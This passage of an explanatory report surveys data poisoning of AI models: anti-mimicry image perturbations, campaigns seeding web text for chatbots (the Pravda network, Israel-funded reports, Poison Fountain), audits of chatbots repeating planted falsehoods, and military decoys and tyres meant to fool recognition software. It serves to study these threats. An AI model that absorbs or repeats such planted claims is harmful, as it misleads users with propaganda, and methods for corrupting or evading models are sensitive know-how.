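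These tools also protect some artworks much better than others, which averages don't show. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six protection methods, not including Glaze, to 300 artworks at nine strengths. They set a threshold at which about half of a mimic's pictures had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When every artwork received the same method and strength, with a limit on the average visible change, 17.8% of the artworks fell short of the threshold, as did 48.4% of the quarter that were hardest to protect. An artwork that was hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others, so switching tools would often not help.

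Kang and colleagues therefore built a program that predicts how well a given artwork will be protected before the artist posts it. It takes roughly a quarter as much computing as fine-tuning a model to measure the protection. Its predictions allow stronger perturbations for difficult pictures and weaker ones for easy pictures, which reduced the share of artworks below the threshold from 17.8% to 3.8% at the same average visibility. Against a mimic who used a strong removal method, though, no setting protected many of the artworks, and the program could only warn the artist in advance.

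The Chicago tools have changed little in response. The current version of Glaze, 2.2, adds support for newer graphics cards, according to Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*. The last update against an attack was 2.1, in 2024. The newest release on Nightshade's download page is 1.0.2, from April 2024, which fixed a fault on Apple computers. Artists who use either program today rely on perturbations designed before LightShed existed.

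## Planted content observed on the live web

An artist who posts a Nightshade image rarely learns whether a crawler collected it. Governments and organised activists publish far more planted content. Researchers and journalists have observed some of this activity, and their reports identify some of the people who want to influence AI models, how much they publish and sometimes what they spend. The effect on the models is harder to establish, because investigators usually look for it by questioning chatbots, and a chatbot can repeat planted text that its model never trained on.

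### Training and lookup

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The software adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model answers from that text and the user's question. Researchers call this retrieval. Through retrieval, a false article can affect an answer within hours of going online, without changing the model's parameters. Data poisoning requires the false text to be in the training data months before anyone asks the question.

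A chatbot's operator can block a website so that later answers no longer draw on it, but removing something the model learned in training requires further training and may not fully succeed.

An auditor can separate the effects of training data from those of web search by switching off search, or by asking about an event after the model's training data ended, which the model can only have looked up. Most audits do neither, because the auditors want to see what an ordinary user would see. Experimenters can also control what the model reads. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models articles from a country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles came from its English-language outlets. Lookup alone can therefore produce the effect many people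 attribute to poisoned training data.

### The Pravda network

The best-documented case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference, exposed the network in February 2024. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

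Estimates of the network's output differ. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, counted an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year, and considered this an underestimate because its sample left out some of the busiest sites. According to Pulse Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, put the rate at about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or about 2.2 million a year, and found that it had risen to as many as 23,000 a day by May 2025.

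Hardly anyone reads these articles. One of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) concludes from the mismatch between output and readership that the network appears to be meant for language models, and names the tactic "LLM grooming". The inference is plausible but indirect, since a contractor paid to publish might also produce millions of articles that nobody reads. The most explicit statement of motive comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow whose stories the network spreads, though he is not known to run it. He told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

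Links to the articles also appear on sites that developers trust more than Pravda's own. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to Pravda in Wikipedia's source lists and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. A developer who blocked every Pravda domain could still collect a Pravda claim from a Wikipedia article that cites it.

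### A third of answers, or a twentieth

The most widely quoted figure, from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), is that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.55% of their answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, chose 15 false claims the network had spread and wrote three prompts for each. One asked neutrally about the claim, one assumed it was true, and one was written as if by a user trying to produce misinformation. Ten chatbots each answered all 45 prompts. They debunked the claim in 48.22% of the 450 answers and gave no useful answer in the rest.

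Only 56 of the 450 answers contained a link to a false Pravda story, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim had no such link. Some of the chatbots never cite sources, and others may have found the claim elsewhere, since Pravda copies its material from other outlets. The result therefore shows that chatbots repeated claims the network had spread, but not that they did so because of the network.

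Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as doubtful. On 22 April 2025 they ran their own test with 13 prompts on four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2). They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to Pravda, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or false.

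Part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. In a third of NewsGuard's prompts, the user was seeking misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends such prompts on the ground that some people use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to include them in a test of misuse, but a chatbot can write a false story on request whether or not anyone has planted one. The lower figure is based on 416 answers to only 13 prompts. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time they received a given prompt, so these answers contain much less information than answers to 416 different prompts would.

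The two groups also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues found that almost all the Pravda links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details mainstream outlets had not covered. They attribute this to data voids, subjects with so few reliable sources that a search turns up whatever exists. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links would have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

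That test is too strict, because a network publishing thousands of articles a day can easily become the only source on an obscure subject. A data void explains why a chatbot picks a Pravda page, but it doesn't show whether someone put the page there for chatbots to find. The researchers acknowledge that people may create some data voids deliberately.

Neither audit tested training separately. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search the web, according to the additional methodological details for their study. Several details suggest that web lookup produced much of what both groups saw. One chatbot in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February, only weeks old. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites that March and began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK instead, according to The Decoder. A model's training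 does not change that quickly. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard also found chatbots repeating false claims about twice as often in August 2025 as a year before. During that year, developers gave the chatbots web access but also made them decline fewer questions, so lookup may explain only part of the increase.

Later audits tested newer chatbots on other false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered news topics in general. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025, and asked the chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each.

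| Audit | Date | Test | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | 45 prompts, 10 chatbots | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 13 prompts, 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 10 claims, 11 chatbots | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| NPR | July 2026 | 30 prompts, 6 chatbots | About 25% did not clearly debunk the claim |

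The rows do not form a trend, because the claims, prompts and scoring all differ. NPR's test shows that searching the web can help chatbots as well as harm them. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June 2026. About a month after the shelling, all six chatbots rejected the premise, almost certainly because they had found the correction by searching. Across all the questions, the chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

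A chatbot's list of sources is a poorer measure. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, asked chatbots about 180 questions on three conflicts in October and November 2025 and told them to cite their sources. State-aligned outlets appeared in 57% of the answers. But that category included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda, and an answer can cite an outlet without repeating anything false.

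### Articles paid for by Israel

US law requires firms that work for foreign governments to file public disclosures, so outsiders know more about who pays for Israel's campaign. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) brings together these filings and investigations by the Guardian, 404 Media and Politico. Havas Media, a French public relations firm working for Israel, and its subcontractor Piro produced reports for the website of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The Guardian found that the institute does not legally exist and has no physical address. It published 124 reports in nine days, totalling more than 560,000 words, and named no authors.

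The site includes a file called llms.txt, which makes its contents easier for language models to process, and Piro sells a service for influencing what chatbots tell people about products. These facts are stronger evidence of motive than anything known about Pravda's operators, although the filing describes the aim only as educating the US public, and the site's "About" page discloses its affiliations. Politico estimates that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing opinion in the United States and $1 billion worldwide. Only some of that money paid for text aimed at chatbots, and the published figures do not show how much.

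The reports contain more text than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but a planted opinion about Israel would have to compete with abundant other text on the subject. The llms.txt file suggests that the campaign may be aimed mostly at chatbots that look up web pages when they answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether the reports changed any chatbot's answers.

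### Activists

Poison Fountain is a project by activists who want to make AI models worse at everything. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Website owners take part by hiding links in their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of the project's faulty code. The Register, a technology news site, first reported on the project in January 2026, and a source in the project told the site that its members work for major US AI companies.

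*Anti-AI in the Wild* found that ordinary filters let most of this code through, but the number of participating websites and the amount of code that any developer has collected are unknown. The activists also face the dilution that Halder and colleagues measured.

Crawler traps aim to waste the crawler operator's time and money, a more modest goal than poisoning a model. A trap is a maze of generated pages that link to one another, so a crawler that enters it keeps downloading worthless text. The trap can succeed even if a filter later discards every page. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, runs one for AI crawlers.

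A Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In a coordinated prank, users posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after the vice president bit him. For a while, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo got an AI summary saying that Trump was dead. AdNews calls this poisoning a language model, but the claim was so recent that the summary tool almost certainly retrieved it from the web rather than learned it in training.

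Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the community because the posts were "clearly satire" and so would not generally mislead anyone. That rule is sensible for human readers, but a moderator who applies it will leave up jokes that software may then report as fact.

### Looking in the training data

Researchers can look for planted text in the web archives that developers use for training data. For DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), investigators at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched one such archive, Common Crawl, for pages from the English-language Pravda site. They found 37 pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. The pages would also have to pass a developer's filters before being used for training.

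The investigators then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that Meta released without post-training and that could not look anything up. They gave it the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued in the original words. They used material from other operations because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles.

The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce anything from a website run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. It also did not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms. Glassbridge's sites load their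 text with scripts, so the archived pages lacked the article text. But the model did complete a press release for a Chinese state television documentary, which Glassbridge sites had carried as plain text.

Reproducing a long, specific passage is good evidence that a model trained on it, but does not show that the model would state the passage's claim as fact when a user asked about it. Failure to reproduce a text is weaker evidence that the model did not train on it, because models memorise mainly what they have seen many times. Llama may therefore have trained on Doppelgänger's pages without memorising them.

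Li and colleagues searched text closer to what models train on. In FineWeb, a public collection of Common Crawl text that has already been filtered and deduplicated, they found 118 million articles from state media in 136 countries. State media supplied only 0.19% of the English pages in the 2025 crawls, down from 0.36% in 2013. Within that share, the portion from outlets whose governments control their editorial line rose from 39% to 93%.

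Most of the final jump came after late 2024, when independent broadcasters similar to the BBC began blocking crawlers and controlled outlets mostly did not. This changed the balance of the training data without any attacker having to publish more. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, but the rise was similar, from 33% to 82%, when they used the 2022 classifications instead.

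State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. Governments wrote most of this material for human readers, so it is not strictly poisoning, but it shows how much text a well-funded publisher can get through ordinary filters.

### Evidence of a change in the model

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such text changes models. The study first compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and articles from an official propaganda app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this material. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents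 came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the copies.

The researchers then further pretrained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model nearly 80% of the time. The other texts also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Because only the training differed, the result cannot be explained by the model looking up text when it answers.

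The figure of 6,400 can't be used to estimate how many articles an attacker would need, though. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, and it was trained on the new articles together at the end of its pretraining. In a commercial model's training data, they would be mixed with a huge amount of other text.

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they looked for indirect signs. When they supplied the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media, the models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. Nine research assistants compared answers that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave to the same questions in Chinese and English. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects.

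A difference between languages does not by itself show how the text reached the answer. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the gap to the information sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language, which can include search results. The retraining experiment supports Waight and colleagues' explanation, but they acknowledge that it may not represent how companies train commercial models. They also believe that China's influence on models has so far been unintentional.

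Corrections may enter models in the same way. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports 2,268 answers from four leading models tested on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models repeated the fabrication in 3% of answers, rejected it in 81%, and left the user unsure in the rest. They rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. Models tended to use a fact-check's vocabulary if it had appeared before their training data ended, which suggests that they had learned the correction in training. The vocabulary analysis was exploratory, and fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories that other people have also debunked.

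### What developers say they remove

Developers rarely describe how they filter propaganda, but *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open multilingual model, describes excluding websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtering Russian-language text by topic. The model's developers knew of nobody who had done this before when training a language model. Meta told NPR that its protections include filtering its models' training data, while OpenAI and Anthropic described how their chatbots are supposed to treat sources when answering.

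A list of banned websites is easy to evade. NewsGuard notes that Pravda keeps adding domains and that the claims it republishes remain available elsewhere. The copies in CulturaX were mostly outside known government and news sites. Filtering by topic can catch more copies but may also discard honest reporting on the same subjects.

Filtering also requires knowing what to look for, and the campaigns described here were unusually visible. Pravda runs many nearly identical websites, Poison Fountain announced its purpose, and Israel's contractors filed reports with the US government. Someone who quietly bought a few expired domains would leave far fewer traces, and the search by Carlini and colleagues could easily have missed them.

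## The public record on militaries shaping what enemy sensors collect

An army that arranges its equipment for an enemy's cameras has less information about what reaches the training data than an activist who plants text for web crawlers. The activist can search Common Crawl for the text afterwards, and some developers publish the filters they use. Governments rarely disclose which images their models train on. Most public information about military training data comes from contract notices, audits, a few open datasets and the Ukrainian government, which wants allies to know what it has. The deceptions are better documented, because someone discovered them or the people responsible wanted credit.

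### American satellite pictures and drone video

Maven first applied computer vision to drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it, according to *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps officer. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023 and reports that the programme has generated millions of labels. In September 2025 the agency awarded Sequoia, its $708 million labelling contract, to the five-year-old company Enabled Intelligence, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The contract also covers work on text, and other parts of the Defense Department can use it.

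Many of the satellite pictures come from private companies. GAO's *National Security Space* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a $4 billion contract under which the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites, buys pictures from Vantor, Planet Labs and BlackSky. Between 2021 and 2025, the office had an average of $200 million to $300 million a year to spend on these pictures. It passes the pictures to NGA, which stores them for the armed forces.

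NGA (2025) describes an image collection used for both intelligence and model training, although images bought for intelligence are not necessarily used for training. The agency's unclassified "data lake" holds 1.4 million images, mostly from commercial camera and radar satellites. More than 200 people in government, industry and universities can use it to build and train models. The agency also trains models on millions of its own written reports. If a decoy fooled the analyst who wrote a report, the mistake could reach a language model through the text, even if the model never processed the image.

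NGA also buys output from outside vendors' models. It announced Luno A, a $290 million contract under which ten vendors compete to supply computer-vision and analytic services (NGA, 2024). An agency that buys finished aircraft counts may know much less about the training images than one that labels its own.

The most detailed public account of how such pictures become training data concerns xView, an open dataset of satellite images. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) notes that NGA and the Pentagon's innovation unit assembled it to encourage work on national security and disaster response. In *xView*, Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) explain that they took the coordinates of airfields, ports, mines and other sites from open-source databases, then checked satellite images of each place to confirm that it contained the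 objects they wanted. They cut the images into one-kilometre squares. Trained workers at a single facility then drew a box around each object and assigned it to one of 60 classes, such as "cargo truck" or "oil tanker". The dataset has about a million labelled objects.

Other workers and supervisors checked the boxes, and experts, including professional imagery analysts, labelled a sample from each batch for comparison. A batch passed only if at least 75% of the workers' boxes in the sample matched the experts' and the workers had found at least 95% of the objects the experts marked.

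These checks compare one person's reading of a picture with another's. They would probably catch a clumsy label, but if a convincing dummy aircraft stood on the apron, the worker, the supervisor and the expert might all call it an aircraft. The way Lam and colleagues chose sites also creates a small opening for the kind of poisoning seen with web-scraped datasets, because someone able to add entries to the open databases could have influenced where the team looked, though not what the satellite recorded there.

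An adversary can also download xView and study it. In *Big Bad Data*, a 2018 Breaking Defense article on the weaknesses of military AI, Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory warned, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." The adversary would not need to change the data to do this. It is unclear how closely xView resembles the classified datasets behind Maven, so xView's labelling procedure is only a rough guide to theirs.

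### Ukraine's footage

Ukraine has disclosed more than any other country about the data its military models train on. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, traces the main dataset to a group of volunteers who later became the Defence Ministry's Avengers team. In 2022 they collected and labelled video from fixed cameras along major roads, which Russian columns were then using. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, traffic past the cameras dried up and the models trained on that footage became less useful. The withdrawal changed what the cameras recorded, though apparently the Russians did not intend to affect the training data.

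The team moved on to drone video, which differed in angle, resolution and the size of the vehicles. It wrote labelling standards so that volunteers and private companies could share the work, and built what it calls a universal military dataset. It also keeps a separate test set, which for a given Russian tank might include pictures of it in several colours of paint, hidden in bushes, and under an anti-drone net.

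In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, opened the country's battlefield data to allies. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that it includes millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) explains that partners may train models on the videos but cannot take them away. The German broadcaster DW calls this "direct access", which seems too strong. If partners cannot freely examine the footage, they presumably have to trust Ukraine's labels and its judgement about which vehicles were real.

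The size of the archive is uncertain. DW reported in June 2026 that it held more than two million hours of video, or 228 years, and was growing by more than five terabytes a day. But Reuters had reported the same two million hours in December 2024 for a different collection, owned by OCHI, a non-profit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. An archive growing that fast would not stay the same size for 18 months, so DW may have repeated the older figure.

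Hours of raw footage are a poor measure of useful training data. A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that properly labelled and cleaned data was in short supply, and that good labels mattered far more than a good model. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), Enabled Intelligence, the American labelling contractor, offers more than 500,000 hours of labelled drone footage from the conflict to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Its chief executive did not disclose where the footage came from, which a buyer would need to know to judge who might have influenced it.

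Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, shows how quickly an enemy's behaviour can enter a training set. CSIS reports that when Russia introduces a new type, the developers need about a week to record enough examples, and they then update every station remotely. Russia supplies all of those examples, so a force that knew about the procedure could in theory fly its first few drones with an unusual sound. But it would then have to keep flying ordinary-sounding drones undetected, and the developers could repeat the process a week later.

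### Where web data reaches military models directly

In some cases the civilian findings apply to military models without any analogy, because the data come from the web.

The most common route is probably pretraining. Someone building a detector for satellite pictures usually takes a model that has already learned to recognise shapes and textures in ordinary photographs, then trains it further on overhead images. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven detectors on three open overhead datasets, including xView and a set of aircraft pictures in which four of the seven classes are military. All eleven started from models trained on ImageNet or COCO, two collections of photographs that researchers gathered from the web.

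This was academic research, but Dutch researchers at TNO reported the same habit among military developers. A poisoned web photograph could therefore influence a military detector even if its later training uses no web pictures. It is unclear whether that influence would survive the second round of training, because Hurt and colleagues measured accuracy, not resistance to poisoning, and the experiments on post-training used language models. ImageNet and COCO are also old and widely copied, so buying an expired domain today would not alter the copies that most developers use.

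Some Ukrainian companies use web data more directly. CSIS reports that they train small models on small datasets collected on the battlefield or from open sources such as social media. One company, ZIR, trained its targeting software on open-source data. The software recognises infantry, civilian cars, tanks and artillery, and can lock a drone onto a target from a kilometre away. Anyone can post a picture of a tank on social media, so an outsider could add images to a weapon's training data without going through a military sensor.

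The probability that such a picture would be included is unknown, because it depends on which accounts the company's staff look at and what they reject, and nobody has measured either in an experiment. A few hundred planted pictures would make up a much larger part of a small dataset than of LAION-400M, but a small team could check every picture in the small one by eye.

Language models are another direct route. Steckler and Winter-Levy write that armed forces increasingly use leading models to rank targets and support decisions, and that these models were trained mostly on the open internet. The pretraining findings of Souly, Zhang and their colleagues are therefore relevant to these models, with the same uncertainty about scale. Social media photographs are a possible but less certain route. NGA analysts use them as open-source intelligence to confirm what satellites show, but the agency's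 public description does not establish that it trains models on them.

### Working between satellite passes

The best-known case of a country hiding activity from satellites by timing is India's preparation for its nuclear tests of May 1998.

A camera satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, on a path that anyone who has tracked it can calculate days ahead. Most such satellites pass over a given place at about the same local time of day, so that shadows are comparable between pictures. When a country has only a few satellites, people on the ground can work out when none is overhead. Someone timing a false edit to a Wikipedia snapshot makes a similar calculation, but India needed its test site to look idle at every pass for weeks.

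India had already failed once to hide preparations for a nuclear test. In late 1995 American satellites detected them at the Pokhran range in Rajasthan. The US ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India called off the test. This also gave India an idea of what American analysts could see.

The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa described the second attempt in his book *Weapons of Peace* (2000). Army engineers did most of the work at night. Before morning they returned heavy machines to where they had stood the day before, so that successive pictures would show no change. Visiting scientists wore army uniforms. India set off three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May, and the US government learned of the first tests from the Indian government's announcement. The concealment seems to have mainly taken soldiers' time and slowed the work, though nobody has published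 what it cost.

American newspapers reported that, despite the concealment, a satellite had photographed signs of the coming test hours beforehand, but that no analyst studied the pictures in time. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA, partly blamed an assumption that India's new government would behave as an American one would. That assumption helped India's deception, which was meant to mislead human analysts.

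If someone had trained a model on pictures of Pokhran from that April, they would probably have wrongly labeled the site "inactive". Anyone with access to the archive could have corrected the label after the announcement, so a deception that ends in a public explosion doesn't corrupt training data for long.

The same method would be harder to use now. GAO reports that one of the American government's commercial suppliers can photograph the same area repeatedly at short intervals, while another can image the entire world every day. Radar satellites, whose operators make up a large part of the suppliers to NGA's data lake, also work at night and through cloud. A force can still calculate when each satellite will pass, but it has less time between passes and can no longer rely on darkness to hide its activity.

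### Decoys in the war in Ukraine

Commanders use decoy weapons to make the enemy record something that is not there. The best-known example is the inflatable tanks that helped persuade Germany in 1944 that the Normandy landings were a feint. Breaking Defense's 2018 article reports that in 1999 Serbian troops put pans of warm water in their decoys because NATO aircraft carried infrared sensors, which a visual copy alone would not fool.

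Both sides in Ukraine use decoys. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company, told CNN in 2023 that it could build a copy of an M777 howitzer for less than $1,000. The real gun costs millions. Inflatech, a Czech company, makes inflatable tanks, aircraft and rocket launchers. Its chief executive told reporters that same year that they cost $10,000 to $100,000 each, but would not confirm that any had gone to Ukraine.

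The most expensive of these decoys costs a hundred times as much as the cheapest because they are different products. Metinvest's early copies only had to look real from a drone, and the company expected to lose them quickly. Soldiers can pack up an inflatable decoy and use it again, and the more elaborate ones also imitate a vehicle's heat or radar reflection. All the figures come from companies with an interest in selling decoys or promoting a war effort. The prices also exclude the crew that has to place the decoy and make its surroundings look occupied.

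Decoy makers and armies judge decoys by how much enemy fire they draw. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in August 2022 that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had spotted the copies and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea. The number comes from Ukraine, which benefited from the deception, but Russia's implausibly high claims of launchers destroyed fit the account. Ukraine disclosed the deception itself after it had worked.

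A missile fired at a wooden launcher shows that someone believed the drone's video. For the video to affect a model, someone would also have to save it and add it to a training set with the label "rocket launcher". That may be less likely in Russia than in Ukraine. Analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia lags behind in organising its footage into unified databases, and that a shortage of cloud storage had made it hard for Russia to keep much of the video.

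Decoys could more plausibly enter training data through retraining. CSIS lists inflatable tanks and false artillery positions among the most pressing problems for target-recognition software, and says they confuse both the software and its operators. Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining often on recent combat footage so that the models recognise the latest deceptions. This works if labellers know which vehicles were fake; otherwise, each update adds decoys labelled as real weapons to the training data. In the same study, CSIS also reports that AI notices decoys that people miss. Both observations come largely from interviews with officials and manufacturers, and the manufacturers stand to gain from the second.

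### Tyres on Russian bombers

In the late summer of 2023, commercial satellite pictures of Engels air base in southern Russia showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of strategic bombers. Their purpose was unclear. A NATO official told CNN that the alliance believed they were meant to protect the aircraft against drones. Other observers suggested they might cushion a small explosion or hide some of the aircraft's heat.

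A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a different explanation, telling an audience in Washington that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Specialists had already suspected something similar, because some cruise missiles find their target in the last seconds by comparing the camera's view with a stored picture. A row of tyres breaks up the outline that the software uses to recognise the aircraft.

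Moore spoke for the side that might attack the aircraft, so the account of the tyres' effect is informed, but the motive for laying them is only an inference. This is still the clearest public case of a military altering a scene in a way that an official has linked to recognition software. No one has published what it cost, but the material was old tyres.

Putting tyres on aircraft is evasion rather than poisoning, because the tyres act on a finished model or a stored reference picture. Used as training data, pictures of these aircraft would probably help the other side. The aircraft were real, as any analyst could see, and a model retrained on correctly labelled pictures of them would learn to recognise a bomber with tyres. The tyres would do lasting harm only if the labels were wrong too.

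### Warships that were somewhere else

Ships use a radio system called the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, mainly to avoid collisions. Large commercial ships must carry it. Warships are exempt but often use it in busy waters. Receivers on shore and on satellites collect the broadcasts, and several websites display them to the public. The system cannot verify that a message comes from the ship it names.

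On the night of 18 June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate, HNLMS Evertsen, leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian navy's main base in Crimea. But both ships were tied up in Odesa all night. The naval news site USNI News reported the discrepancy within days, because public webcams in the port had streamed live pictures of the ships.

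Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst with the monitoring groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, then searched for similar cases. He found false tracks for about a hundred warships, mostly from NATO and other European countries, going back to August 2020. For some, he obtained satellite pictures that showed empty sea at the reported position. Nobody has publicly established who created the tracks. The cost is also unknown but was probably small, since faking a position takes a radio transmitter or, on websites that accept data from volunteers, perhaps only an internet connection.

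The false tracks were probably meant for people to see. A track that seems to show a NATO warship approaching a Russian base could support an accusation or confuse an officer in a crisis. Merchant ships also falsify their positions, but to hide visits to ports under sanctions.

AIS is more closely connected to training data than the other cases, because developers use it to label images. The Pentagon's innovation unit and Global Fishing Watch built xView3, an open dataset of satellite radar images, partly by matching the bright spots in each image to AIS positions. When a label comes from AIS, the ship's own crew provides some of the information, as a web page's author does for LAION-400M, whereas in xView a worker with no connection to the ship chose the label.

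A phantom warship would do little harm to such a dataset, because there would be no bright spot at its reported position to match. A real ship that broadcasts a false identity or type could do more harm, because its image could enter the dataset with the wrong label. Developers can limit this by having people review the matches, as the makers of xView3 did for part of their data.

### The evidence on corrupted military models

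These deceptions targeted people, weapons or software that matches pictures. The published accounts give no sign that planners in India, Ukraine or Russia were trying to alter a model that an enemy would train later. But officials have worried about this for years. A 2018 Breaking Defense article, which drew on officials from the National Security Agency, NGA and the US Army, warned that an enemy might feed false data to an AI system until it learned the enemy's version of reality.

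Public sources offer little evidence of whether this has happened. Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that poisoned models are a greater danger to the Pentagon than fake videos, but says it is unclear whether the department has encountered the problem in its own systems. The article cites civilian evidence, mainly the Atlantic Council's search of Common Crawl and the 250-document experiment. It wrongly presents the experiment as evidence that the data behind widely used models already contains hostile content.

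In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) warns that poisoning could affect targeting and reconnaissance. The four real-world cases it features are all civilian. Two are the Pravda network and the study of Wikipedia and LAION by Carlini and colleagues. In the third, users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post offensive messages in 2016. In the fourth, researchers in 2018 corrupted medical data used to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Only the Tay and Pravda cases involved outsiders acting on real systems.

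Unlike most military writers, Strom ran an experiment. The thesis compares poisoning with altering the input to a finished model, using simple classifiers that learn to separate two groups of computer-generated points. The tests can illustrate how a few false examples move the boundary between two classes. Because they involved no pictures, sensors or labellers, they cannot show whether an army could get those examples into an enemy's training set.

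## Which findings about the attacker's cost apply to military collection

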